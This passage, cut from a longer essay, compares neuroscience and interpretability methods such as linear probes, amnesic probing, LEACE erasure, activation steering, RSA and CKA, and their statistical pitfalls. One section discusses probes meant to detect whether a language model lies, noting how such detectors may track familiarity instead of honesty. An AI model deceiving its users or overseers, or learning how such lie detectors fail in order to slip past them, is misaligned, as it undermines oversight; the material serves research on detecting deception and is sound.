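where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. A pattern far from the boundary is a clear case of its category, and a pattern close to it is ambiguous. If the brain makes its decision from something like this pattern, people should respond faster to the clear cases. In a thesis that includes this work, Grootswagers (2022) reports that distance predicted reaction times and accuracy, as well as quantities from a standard model of how people reach decisions. But category information was decodable across much of the visual system, and it predicted behaviour in only a subset of those places.

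Errors can provide more specific evidence that the brain uses decoded information. *Does decoding the brain tell us about the mind* (2021), from the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, describes a 2019 study by Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues. Patterns in certain frontal and parietal regions predicted which sort of error a person would make, and patterns elsewhere did not. A lapse of attention might both weaken a pattern and cause a mistake, so weak patterns and mistakes could be linked even if the brain doesn't use the patterns. A lapse less easily explains why a pattern predicts the particular mistake.

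Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein accept that such results are better evidence than decoding alone, but not that they are enough. In one experiment, activity in the primary visual cortex predicted whether people perceived a visual illusion. That area mainly encodes simple properties such as orientation and brightness, so Ritchie and colleagues think its activity more likely influenced later areas, which then determined what people perceived. More generally, a region may contain information that correlates with what the brain uses, but in a format that later stages cannot read directly.

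They propose requiring a psychologically plausible account of how the information leads to the behaviour. Psychologists have long modelled objects as points in a space where similar objects lie close together, and used the distances between them to predict choices and reaction times. A researcher can check whether the patterns in a brain region have the same arrangement. In one study, people rated how similar images of animals and objects were. In the brain regions whose patterns matched the ratings, the patterns lay mostly along a single scale from inanimate to animate, with no sharp division between the two. The distance-to-boundary studies are another example of this approach, because they take their prediction from an existing theory of how people make decisions.

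This makes the inference more demanding, and Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein acknowledge that the existing studies do not settle what the brain represents. The evidence is still correlational, so two regions with the same arrangement of patterns would both predict the behaviour even if only one caused it. Kriegeskorte and Douglas write that experimenters should ideally control the neural activity and see what changes downstream.

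### A better case for linear probes

The weakest step in the argument for the dictum infers what the system can read from what a linear decoder can read. This inference is better supported for transformers, the design behind most current language models. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, point out that transformers pass information along through linear operations. The part of an attention layer that carries information from one token's vector to another's multiplies the vector by fixed matrices, and so does the final step, which scores each possible next token.

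They prove that if such an operation reads a feature, the feature must occupy the same directions in every context. In the proof, a linear reader with weights w computes w·h from an activation vector h. If two contexts give the same output, their activation vectors can differ only in directions at right angles to w, which do not affect the output. A linear probe can therefore find the feature.

One experiment tested the role of linear reading by training small transformers on division in modular arithmetic, with a nonlinear final step in place of the usual linear one. In some runs the network answered about 95% of new problems correctly, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20% right. In other runs the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the probe succeeded. So a network with a nonlinear reader can use information that a linear probe misses.

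The theorem shows that a linear probe can find whatever a linear stage reads, which helps explain why linear probes work so well on language models. But it doesn't justify the dictum, because a probe may also find information that no stage reads. Each layer's vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and many weighted sums of these dimensions may distinguish verbs from nouns without any later part of the model computing those sums.

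Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021 that models contain such unused information. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a grammatical property, such as the tense of the verb, was the same in every example. The property could not help with the task, but probes could still decode it from the trained models' activations. Hu and colleagues cite this result and that of Grootswagers and colleagues as examples of the same dissociation, one in a network and the other in a brain.

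### Removing what a probe finds

In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues proposed a more direct test called amnesic probing. They removed a property from a model's activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. If the model relied on the property, its predictions should become less accurate.

The removal uses a method called iterative nullspace projection. Take a property with two values, such as singular and plural:

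1. Record the activation vector h for many words, and train a linear probe to predict the property. Call its weight vector w.
2. Subtract the part of each activation that lies along w:

   h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

Now w·h′ = 0 for every word, so the probe gives singular and plural words the same score.
3. Train a new probe on the altered activations. If it does better than always choosing the most common value, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does.
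4. Put the altered activations back into the model, run the rest of the computation, and compare the new predictions with the original ones.

A probe for a property with many values has many weight vectors, and each round removes all of their directions. Repeated rounds can delete a large part of the space, which would harm the model whatever those directions represented. Elazar and colleagues therefore compared the damage with the damage from removing the same number of random directions.

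In BERT, removing part-of-speech information made word predictions much worse than removing random directions did. Removing information about where phrases begin and end had almost no effect, although probes could decode it well above chance. Across the properties tested, probe accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model depended on a property.

Amnesic probing removes only information that a linear probe can decode, so a nonlinear part of the model might still recover the property. It can also remove too much. If plural nouns tend to appear with certain topics, deleting the direction for plurals may also delete some information about the topic, and comparing the result with the effect of deleting random directions does not control for this.

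More recent work has tried to measure reliance without deleting anything. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) used the gradient of the training loss, which measures how a very small change in each activation affects the model's prediction error. They calculated what share of the squared gradient fell within the directions a probe had found for a concept. In a layer with 1,000 dimensions, 10 random directions would contain about 1% of it on average. If the concept's 10 directions contain 4%, the enrichment is fourfold, or 2 on their base-2 logarithmic scale. They then subtracted the score for a control task with arbitrary labels and called the result Concept Energy.

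They followed 12 properties through the training of two Pythia language models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Decodability generally rose and stayed high. Concept Energy for parts of speech peaked early and then fell, although it remained above zero. Across the 12 properties, the first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. The training objective was thus most sensitive to many of these directions while the information was still becoming decodable. A rise in probe accuracy late in training therefore does not necessarily mean that the model depends more on the information. However, Concept Energy measures only the effect of tiny changes to the activations. A model could be insensitive to those and still fail if the information were removed completely.

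### Reading directions and changing directions

Researchers who find a direction with a probe commonly use the same direction to change the model. This is often a mistake, because some of a probe's weights serve only to cancel noise, as in the earlier two-voxel example. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish between a filter, the weights that best extract a signal from the data, and an activation pattern, which describes how the data change when the signal changes.

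Consider a layer with two units. Let s be a signal for whether a sentence is about a face, and d a signal for something unrelated, such as the length of the sentence. Suppose that

x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

The best way to read s is again to subtract, so the filter is (1, −1). But when s increases by 1, only unit 1 changes, so the activation pattern is (1, 0).

Suppose that s = 1 and d = 3, so the activations are (4, 3), and someone wants to increase s by 1. Adding the activation pattern gives (5, 3), which is what the layer would contain if s were 2 and d were still 3. Adding the filter gives (5, 2), which corresponds to s = 3 and d = 2. This increases the face signal by twice the intended amount and also lowers the length signal, so any later part of the model that uses the sentence's length receives the wrong value.

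Deleting the filter's direction, as in step 2 of amnesic probing, causes a related problem. It replaces each activation with the average of the two, which is 3.5 in this example and s/2 + d in general. The original probe now fails, but s is still partly readable, so the method needs further rounds. A second round would remove everything in this small layer, including d. A cleaner procedure reads s with the filter and subtracts it along the activation pattern, which leaves d in both units, here (3, 3). LEACE, an erasure method that Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, does this in any number of dimensions.

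Haufe and colleagues derive a formula for converting one into the other. For a single signal,

a = Σw / σ²

where w is the filter, a is the activation pattern, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how they vary together, and σ² is the variance of the filter's output. The two point in the same direction for certain only if the units vary independently and by the same amount. In another of their examples, the best classifier gives twice as much weight to an uninformative channel as to the informative one, because using both raises the correlation with the correct answer from 0.83 to 0.92.

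The activation pattern is a better choice for an intervention, but it still summarizes correlations. If sentences about faces in the dataset tend to be longer, the pattern will include some of the length signal, and adding it will change both the face signal and the length signal.

### Errors that a probe detects and steering does not correct

Activation steering changes what a model does by adding a direction to its activations. It has worked for some broad behaviours, such as whether a model refuses a request. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tested whether it could also correct mistakes in medical reasoning.

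Liu had Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, answer 10,178 medical exam questions ten times each. If the model got a question right at least 60% of the time, Liu classed its wrong answers to that question as "overthinking". These made up 31% of all wrong answers and looked like good candidates for correction, since the model could usually answer the questions. A probe distinguished them from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, modestly better than the 66.7% from always guessing "other", and identified only 34% of the overthinking errors. Separating overthinking errors from correct answers was easier, with a peak accuracy of 81.5%.

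Liu then tried 29 ways of steering the model on 1,273 questions, including directions from probes or from differences between average activations, and changes to several layers at once. None improved accuracy. The same code did steer refusals, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation. Nine set-ups on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, also had no significant effect.

The choice between filters and activation patterns does not explain the failure, because Liu also tried the difference between average activations, which is an activation pattern in Haufe's sense. Liu's probes and average differences classified three types of error almost equally well, at 51.2% and 51.5%, although they pointed in quite different directions. Similar accuracy therefore doesn't single out one direction to change.

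Liu's explanation is that information about the errors overlaps with information the model needs for the task. About 88% of the overthinking direction was shared with a general difference between wrong and right answers, and steering along the shared part reduced accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. Erasing the overthinking direction with LEACE lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while random erasures raised it by 0.3. This is good evidence that the model depends on something along that direction, but weaker evidence that it depends on information about its errors, since the damage could come from whatever else the direction carries.

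The timing suggests another explanation. Liu's main probe read the activations at the last token, after the model had written its answer. A probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, reached only 54.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Some of what the later probe detected may therefore have been a consequence of the error, and changing that would not be expected to prevent the error.

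Similar results have appeared in other areas, some with much more accurate probes. Liu cites a 2026 study by Basu and colleagues in which a probe detected hazards in clinical triage almost perfectly (it scored 0.98, where guessing scores 0.5), but four kinds of intervention failed to make the model act on the information. In a 2025 comparison by Wu and colleagues, simple probes detected concepts best, but written instructions changed the model's behaviour more effectively than any steering method. Liu also cites a 2026 study by Nadaf in which, conversely, steering worked where decoding did not.

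The models may still have used the information despite these failures. Liu tested only fixed steering, which adds the same vector for every question, but a model might use a signal in a way that depends on its other activations. Correcting medical answers may require a different change for each question. A fixed vector suits refusal better, because refusal is closer to a single yes-or-no choice.

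### Probes for truth and honesty

If a probe could detect whether a language model treats a statement as true, developers could compare its output with the model's answers to look for lies. To build one, researchers usually train a linear probe on statements known to be true or false. Several groups have reported high accuracy since 2023.

Such a probe may be detecting something that only correlates with truth. True statements in a dataset might be more familiar, more plausible or closer to what most people believe. A fair test would include popular misconceptions and obscure facts, which a probe that detects familiarity would misclassify. It would also change the form of the statements. In 2023 Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes trained on ordinary statements did badly on their negations, which a probe that detects truth should handle easily.

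Even a probe that passed these tests would detect truth as the researchers labelled it, not honesty. Honesty depends on whether a model's statements match the information it otherwise relies on. If a model has learned a false date for a battle and repeats it, the statement is wrong but not a lie. To show that a probe tracks the model's own information, researchers need cases where that information differs from the facts. They also need independent evidence of what the information is, such as whether the model uses the false date when it works out the order of events.

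To show that a model relies on the information a probe reads, researchers also have to change that information. In a 2024 study, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark added a truth direction to a model's activations and made the model treat false statements as true, and true statements as false. Directions computed from the difference between average activations affected the output more than those from ordinary trained classifiers, as one would expect if the first are activation patterns and the second are filters. This is much better evidence than decoding accuracy. But if the model's only task is to label statements as true or false, the intervention may act on its choice of label. A more convincing experiment would shift the activations along the truth direction for one fact and check whether conclusions that depend on that fact change too, while unrelated answers stay the same and adding random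 vectors of equal size has no such effect.

A probe can be useful as a warning even if no test has shown that the model uses the information it decodes. Liu's probe for correct answers did not help to fix wrong ones, but it could help decide which answers to withhold. Given one right and one wrong answer from a separate test set, it ranked the right one higher 61% of the time, slightly better than the five other measures of uncertainty that Liu tried. A probe's predictions must still hold in the situations where people want to rely on them, and for a lie detector these are the hardest to test. Researchers can label statements about geography as true or false, and they can instruct a model to lie, but they have few confirmed examples of a model deceiving someone without instructions. A probe trained on the first two kinds of example may respond to something that is absent from the third.

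## Comparing representations by their similarity structure

A probe has one weight for each unit in the layer it reads, so it cannot be reused on a network with different units. The same problem arises between brains. *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues, 2008) notes that no neuron-by-neuron match between two individuals can exist, if only because they have different numbers of neurons. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), which set out RSA as a general method, explains that testing a computational model against brain data would likewise require deciding which unit of the model corresponds to which neuron or voxel. RSA avoids that decision by comparing relations between stimuli.

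### From responses to a single number

An analysis of two systems takes four steps:

1. Show the first system a set of stimuli and record its activity pattern for each, with one number per neuron, voxel or unit.
2. For every pair of stimuli, calculate how much the two patterns differ. A common measure is 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the patterns across neurons. It is 0 for patterns with the same profile and 1 for unrelated ones. Enter the results in a table with one row and one column per stimulus, called a representational dissimilarity matrix.
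3. Do the same for the second system, with the same stimuli in the same order.
4. Correlate the two tables, counting each pair of stimuli once and leaving out the diagonal, which compares each stimulus with itself.

Suppose the stimuli are a cat, a dog and a bridge. In a monkey, the dissimilarities between response patterns might be 0.3 for cat and dog, 0.9 for cat and bridge, and 1.0 for dog and bridge. In a person they might be 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The order is the same, so both brains respond relatively similarly to the cat and the dog. The monkey's numbers can come from neurons and the person's from voxels, because patterns are only compared within one brain. A layer of an artificial network could equally take the person's place.

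The idea came from psychology, where researchers had compared similarity judgements since at least 1970. *Representational maps in the brain* (Noda, Aschauer and colleagues, 2024) credits an earlier group with formulating the approach and applying it to brain scans. The choices in steps 2 and 4 affect the result. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends correlating the ranks of the dissimilarities instead of their values, since a scanner may distort the distances between patterns while roughly preserving their order. As with decoders, researchers shuffle labels to estimate what chance would produce, here the stimulus labels of one table. An ordinary significance test would be wrong because all the pairs that include the cat depend on the same measurement of the cat.

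### Monkeys and people

Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed two monkeys and four people the same 92 pictures of faces, bodies, natural objects and artificial objects. They used recordings from 674 neurons in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, and from the 316 voxels in the same human region that had responded most strongly to objects in separate scanner runs. For each species, they measured how much the responses differed between the two pictures in each of the 4,186 possible pairs. These dissimilarities had a correlation of 0.49 between monkeys and humans, more than chance would explain.

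In both species, the main division was between animate and inanimate objects, and faces and bodies formed separate groups among the animate ones. The analysis did not use category labels, so the researchers had not imposed these groups. But a few shared categories could have produced the whole correlation. Kriegeskorte and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within categories, and found correlations of 0.51 among animate objects and 0.20 among inanimate ones. They found no significant correlation among the 12 human faces (−0.05) or the 12 animal faces (0.12). Twelve pictures give only 66 pairs, so the study could have missed a real correlation. Alternatively, each species may represent faces of its own species in a special way.

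A correlation of 0.49 means that one table predicts about a quarter of the variation in the other. Measurement noise lowers the correlation, so the true value is probably higher. The correlation measures how similarly the two brains group objects, and different mechanisms could produce the same grouping.

### Centered kernel alignment

CKA applies the same idea with a different measure of similarity. Let X be a table of one network's activations, with one row per input and one column per unit, and Y the same for a second network. After subtracting each column's average, compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry K_ij is the dot product of the first network's activation vectors for inputs i and j, and is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. Then

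CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

where each sum runs over all i and j. The score is 1 if one matrix is a multiple of the other. RSA usually compares dissimilarities and leaves out the diagonal, whereas CKA compares dot products and includes it.

Rotating the activation space or multiplying all activations by the same number leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others changes it. Earlier scores based on canonical correlation are unaffected by such stretching. The rationale is that the next layer's weights could compensate for it. However, Kornblith and colleagues proved that any score with this property cannot distinguish between representations that have at least as many independent directions as there are inputs.

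One layer-matching test used ten separately trained copies of a ten-layer image network. Each layer in one copy should be most similar to the layer at the same depth in another. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% and 10.6% for two versions of canonical correlation and 45.4% for linear regression. This advantage did not extend to transformers trained to translate, where all the measures did reasonably well.

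Kornblith and colleagues then used CKA to study a network made eight times deeper by repeating its layers. More than half of the layers had nearly the same similarity structure as the last one. This was consistent with the accuracy of classifiers trained on each layer, which stopped improving less than halfway through the network. They also compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, and found that the early layers were alike and the later ones less so.

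### Similar inputs make unrelated networks look alike

Two photographs with similar colours in the same places will produce similar activations in the first layers of almost any network, even an untrained one. Each network's similarity matrix therefore partly reflects the similarities between the pictures themselves, which makes the matrices of different networks resemble each other.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, showed this with 20 photographs and two pairs of ResNets. One pair was a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10. The other was two copies of a trained network, each with different large random changes added to every weight. In the first layer, the trained pair had a CKA of 0.95 and the randomly altered pair had 0.99.

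Their correction uses regression. Let K₀ be the similarity matrix of the raw images. They find the number α for which αK₀ best matches K, subtract it to get

K′ = K − αK₀

and do the same for the other network. CKA on the remainders was 0.72 for the trained pair and 0.43 for the random pair, so the order was now what one would expect.

A larger test compared 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on ImageNet, and counted how many scored higher than pairs of random networks normally do. In the fourth of eight blocks, all 50 exceeded that level on the corrected score. On ordinary CKA, none or 28% did, depending on how the researchers had made the random networks. From the fifth block onward, no more than 4% did on either score. Later layers trained on different pictures could really differ as much as random ones do, so this may not be a failure of the method.

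The comparison between monkeys and humans faced the same confound. Human dissimilarities in the inferior temporal cortex had a correlation of 0.38 with those in early visual areas, which suggests that some visual similarity carries over from one stage to the next. Instead of subtracting it, Kriegeskorte and colleagues calculated similarity matrices from the pictures' colours, their silhouettes and a model of cells in the primary visual cortex. None of these matrices reproduced the animate and inanimate groups, so the categories shared by monkeys and people are unlikely to be a by-product of the pictures' simple visual properties.

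Subtraction can also remove too much. The corrected score measures only what two networks share beyond pixel similarity. If both networks keep visually similar pictures close together and rely on this in later processing, the score leaves out something real they have in common.

### Wider and deeper models score higher by chance

High scores can also occur with no shared input. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated two unrelated tables of random numbers, each with 200 rows and 8,192 columns, realistic sizes for comparing language models on 200 sentences. The tables had a CKA of 0.976.

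The diagonal is responsible. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles, so each is similar only to itself. Both similarity matrices then have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones everywhere else, and CKA treats them as almost identical. For independent random data with n inputs and d units in each network, the expected score is roughly

CKA ≈ d / (n + d)

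which gives 0.976 for Tang's example. Getting it below 0.1 would take more than 70,000 inputs. Real activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so their chance baseline is lower, but it still rises with width. When Tang and colleagues used a version of CKA that removes the diagonal's effect, the score for random data fell to 0.001. The baseline may also have raised the uncorrected scores in Cui's demonstration, which used only 20 photographs.

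In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify a further bias that comes from depth. Researchers rarely know in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they often compare all of them and report the highest score. Models with 12 and 24 layers give 288 scores, and models with 40 and 80 layers give 3,200. The highest of 3,200 chance results will tend to be higher than the highest of 288, which is a multiple comparisons problem. The increase is slow, since the upper limit they derive grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of layer pairs. But larger models are usually both deeper and wider, so the two biases add up.

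Their correction works with any similarity score:

1. Calculate the score s with the inputs correctly paired, so that row i of both tables comes from the same input.
2. Shuffle the rows of one table and calculate the score again. Each row now pairs two unrelated inputs, so any similarity that remains is due to chance.
3. Repeat the shuffle, 200 times in their experiments, and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the chance scores exceed.
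4. Rescale the original score:

   s_cal = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

For instance, a pair of wide models might have a score of 0.90 and a threshold of 0.80, while a pair of narrow models has a score of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.10. The corrected score is 0.50 for both pairs.

If the researcher plans to report the highest score across layers, the correction has to account for that choice. Each shuffle applies the same new order to all layers of one model, and the researcher records the highest score among all the layer pairs. These highest scores determine the threshold. Gröger and colleagues confirmed with random data that correcting each layer pair separately and then picking the best one still inflates the results.

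### Do large models converge on one representation?

These biases affect the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations become more alike, even if one network processes images and another text. Huh and colleagues suggested that this happens because the networks are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. Much of the evidence consisted of similarity scores that rose with model size, but such a rise would also occur by chance.

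Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis on 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images and their accompanying texts. The ratio of units to inputs ranged from 0.19 in the narrowest model to 8 in the widest. By the rough formula above, the CKA of random data would rise from 0.16 to 0.89 over this range.

CKA and Procrustes distance, which is measured after rotating one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible, both depend on the whole arrangement of inputs. Mutual nearest neighbours is a more local score. For each item, it takes the ten closest images in the vision model and the ten closest texts in the language model, and counts the items that appear on both lists. The overlap expected by chance is 10/1,023 of each list, or about 1%, however wide the models are. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language models' capability.

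| Score | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Width and depth therefore produced most of the apparent convergence in overall structure, but not the growing agreement about neighbours. A version of CKA restricted to short distances showed no alignment after correction, so the models increasingly match in which items they place close together, but not in how close. The results for video and text were similar, although agreement about neighbours grew clearly only with the two largest video models.

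Gröger and colleagues call the surviving claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, and write that it "refines rather than refutes" the original. This is logically fair, since two models with the same overall structure would also agree on which items are neighbours, though the reverse doesn't follow. But it is generous to the original hypothesis, because two models of a single reality could be expected to agree on more than which items are neighbours.

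It is also unclear how much we can infer about reality from the neighbour result. Shuffling the inputs breaks every link between two sets of activations, including similarity that both networks take directly from their inputs. The correction therefore shows that two representations are related, but not that learning caused the relation. Shared input is less of a problem when one model processes pixels and the other processes text. Still, pictures that look alike often come with texts that use the same words, and quite simple processing might preserve some of this correspondence.

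Tang and colleagues measured how much training contributes to the similarity between language models' representations. They gave 200 questions to seven pretrained models, none derived from another, and used the version of CKA without the diagonal bias. Scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 and averaged 0.69. With random weights, the same seven designs averaged 0.46. Training therefore made the models more alike, but two thirds of the similarity was already present in the untrained networks. This is compatible with the lack of a trend in Gröger's corrected CKA, because Tang's models all process text and the comparison measured how similar they are rather than whether similarity grows with size.

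### Features with high variance dominate the score

Even a score with no chance component gives more weight to some properties than to others. CKA weights each direction in activation space by how much the activations vary along it. Kornblith and colleagues considered this an advantage, because the directions with the most variance are the most consistent between training runs. But a property can be easy to decode while explaining very little variance, as the encoding models in the section on decoders showed.

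Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, built networks in which they could compare variance with importance. One small network received 32 binary inputs and had to produce two answers. The easy answer was a copy of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The network learned to give both perfectly, including for inputs it had not seen.

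The two features were equally important to the task, and the layer just before the output had to supply both. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one only around 5%. The network still used the hard feature. Shifting the activations along its direction could reverse all the hard answers without affecting the easy ones, and the shift needed was smaller than for the easy feature.

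A simplified calculation shows what this does to CKA. Suppose a network has one direction for each feature, with variances of 0.50 and 0.05, and ignore everything else in the layer. Compare it with a network that represents only the easy feature:

CKA = 0.50 / √(0.50² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.995

For a network that represents only the hard feature, the numerator is 0.05 and the score is about 0.10. The first network does both tasks, but by this measure it is almost identical to one that can do only the easy task.

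RSA on the trained networks gave the same kind of result. Networks that computed both features looked very similar to those that computed only the easy one. Networks trained only on the hard feature did not look very similar even to each other. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard tasks resembled networks trained on easier tasks more than they resembled other networks trained on the same hard tasks.

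The experiments suggest two causes. First, networks learn easy features before hard ones, and features learned early take up more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Second, networks can compute hard features in several ways. To determine whether exactly one of A and B is true, a network can detect "A or B" and rule out "A and B", or it can detect "A without B" and "B without A" separately. The intermediate results differ, so two networks can give the same answers with different similarity matrices. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted all the patterns in its four inputs.

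Easy features do not always dominate the variance, so there is no simple correction. ResNets trained to name the colour, texture and shape of an object devoted more variance to shape, although colour was easier to learn. A researcher can sometimes limit the problem by comparing only inputs that share the same value of the easy feature, which removes the variance between its two values. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did something similar when they compared monkey and human representations using only animate objects.

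Variance also affects how researchers judge models of the brain. They often treat the match between two people's brains, called the noise ceiling, as the best a model could achieve. Lampinen and colleagues point out that some of the mismatch between people may not be noise. If two people carry out the same difficult computation in different ways, their brains will match poorly on it, and the ceiling will be too low. A model could then reach the ceiling by sharing only their simpler features.

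### Equivalent codes with different similarity matrices

The reverse error is also possible, where the scores make two systems that do the same thing look different. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example small enough to work through by hand.

Four neurons represent the direction of an arrow, and their preferred directions are spaced 90° apart. A neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between the arrow and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. The preferred directions can be up, right, down and left, or all four can be rotated by an offset φ. The table lists the four activations for arrows at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°.

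| Arrow | Activations at offset 0° | Activations at offset 45° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.71, 0, 0, 0.71 |
| 90° | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0 |
| 180° | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.71, 0.71, 0 |
| 270° | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.71, 0.71 |

At an offset of 0°, arrows 90° apart activate entirely different neurons, so the dot product of their patterns is 0. At 45° they have one active neuron in common, and the dot product is 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5. In general it is

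similarity of neighbouring arrows = sin φ cos φ

which rises from 0 to 0.5 as the offset goes from 0° to 45°, and then falls back to 0 at 90°.

Both codes contain the same information in an equally usable form. Subtracting neuron 3 from neuron 1 gives the cosine of the angle between the arrow and neuron 1's preferred direction, and subtracting neuron 4 from neuron 2 gives the sine. Together these determine the arrow's direction at any offset. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove more generally that the offset makes no difference to performance on any task that treats all directions alike, as long as the readout turns with it. This remains true with the usual kinds of neural noise.

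For these four arrows, the CKA between the two codes is about 0.82. The correlation used in RSA is undefined, because at 0° all six dissimilarities are equal. Noda and colleagues compare a code in which all items are equally distinct from one another to a randomised list, which contains no information about how the items are related. The four arrows at offset 0° look like such a list. An arrow at 45° would activate neurons 1 and 2 equally and so fall between its neighbours, but the test did not include one. The choice of stimuli can therefore hide or exaggerate the difference between two codes.

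The effect shrinks quickly as neurons are added, if each still responds to half of the circle. With 16 neurons, the largest change in similarity is about 0.025 instead of 0.5. But networks do not always spread their neurons out. In some training runs, 15 neurons aligned with only four directions, and in others, a penalty on activity silenced all but four neurons. In both cases, the similarity matrix could vary as much as in the small example.

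Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained 1,000 networks to reproduce rotated pictures of a handwritten Japanese character. The more two networks' offsets differed, the lower their CKA was (correlation −0.91). The offset was not clearly related to how well a network reproduced the pictures. Similarity matrices in animals' brains also change over time, and this result is a reason not to assume that such changes affect what the brain can do.

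Cui's correction for similar inputs cannot in general remove this effect, and a score could ignore the offset only if it took the symmetry into account. Counting the two codes as different is not always an error. Each test arrow activates one neuron at an offset of 0° but two at 45°, which matters to someone studying how a code is distributed across neurons. The offset also matters if some directions have a special meaning, as "up" does for an animal that has to keep its balance.

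### Questions that similarity scores can answer

A corrected score gives good evidence on whether two representations are related at all. The shuffled data provide a meaningful zero, and the method of Gröger and colleagues limits false positives to the chosen rate, as long as the inputs are interchangeable. Frames from the same video are not interchangeable, so a fair shuffle would have to keep them together. The upper part of the scale has no comparable standard, so a corrected CKA of 0.5 does not show whether two networks are half as similar as they could usefully be.

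Similarity measures are also suitable for matching layers between copies of a network, because the comparison is relative and the correct match is known. Cui and colleagues found that their corrected CKA still identified the corresponding layers in separately trained ResNets. Most of the biases have less effect here because the networks have the same design and receive the same inputs.

The scores are also useful for finding faults in models of the brain. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, a study that extended the monkey and human work, notes that HMAX, an earlier model of the inferior temporal cortex, did not reproduce the animate and inanimate groups. The paper also cites evidence that these similarities matter for behaviour. People see two objects as more alike when the patterns in this region are less distinct, and both people and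 monkeys confuse such objects more often. A model without the groups therefore lacks something that affects behaviour. The ring example does not weaken this conclusion much, because no rotation turns animals into tools and leaves the task unchanged.

Similarity is much weaker evidence that two systems work in the same way or have the same origin. Some developers have used CKA to detect whether one language model is a modified copy of another. In one such method, REEF, a score below 0.5 counts as a sign that the models are unrelated. Tang and colleagues tested it on the original and instruction-trained versions of seven models, and every unrelated pair scored above 0.5. Correcting for the diagonal lowered the average for unrelated pairs from 0.718 to 0.646, but their scores still overlapped with those of related pairs. The original version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.674 with its instruction-trained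 version and 0.685 with Qwen2.5-7B, from which it was not derived.

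## Inferring function from damage to a part

Damage to a brain region can show that the region is necessary for a task, which recordings of its activity alone cannot. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) reports that statistical models using only stroke location now account for more than 60% of the variation in the severity of long-term aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. But a region can be necessary for many reasons, and neuropsychologists have long disagreed over how much a deficit reveals about what the lost region did.

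### One deficit or two

Broca's patient of 1861 could say little more than one syllable but seemed to understand much of what people told him. This is a single dissociation, meaning that damage impaired one task and spared another. A patient might lose speech and keep comprehension only because speech is harder, so the dissociation does not show that the damaged region handles speech and not comprehension. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, illustrate the problem with an injured knee. Someone with a bad knee may walk normally but be unable to run, even though both need the knee, because running demands more of it.

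In 1874 Carl Wernicke described patients with the reverse pattern. They spoke fluently but understood poorly, and their damage was further back in the left hemisphere. Speech cannot be both harder and easier than comprehension, so difficulty alone cannot explain both patterns. The table gives invented scores, in percent correct, for a system that scores 95 on both tasks when undamaged.

| Pattern | Damage to A: task 1, task 2 | Damage to B: task 1, task 2 | Reasonable conclusion |
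|---|---|---|---|
| Single dissociation | 50, 95 | not tested | A matters for task 1, which may just be harder |
| Same task worse each time | 50, 80 | 30, 70 | Task 1 may be harder wherever the damage is |
| Reversed preference | 90, 80 | 30, 40 | One shared resource could still explain it |
| Double dissociation | 50, 95 | 95, 50 | One shared resource cannot explain it |
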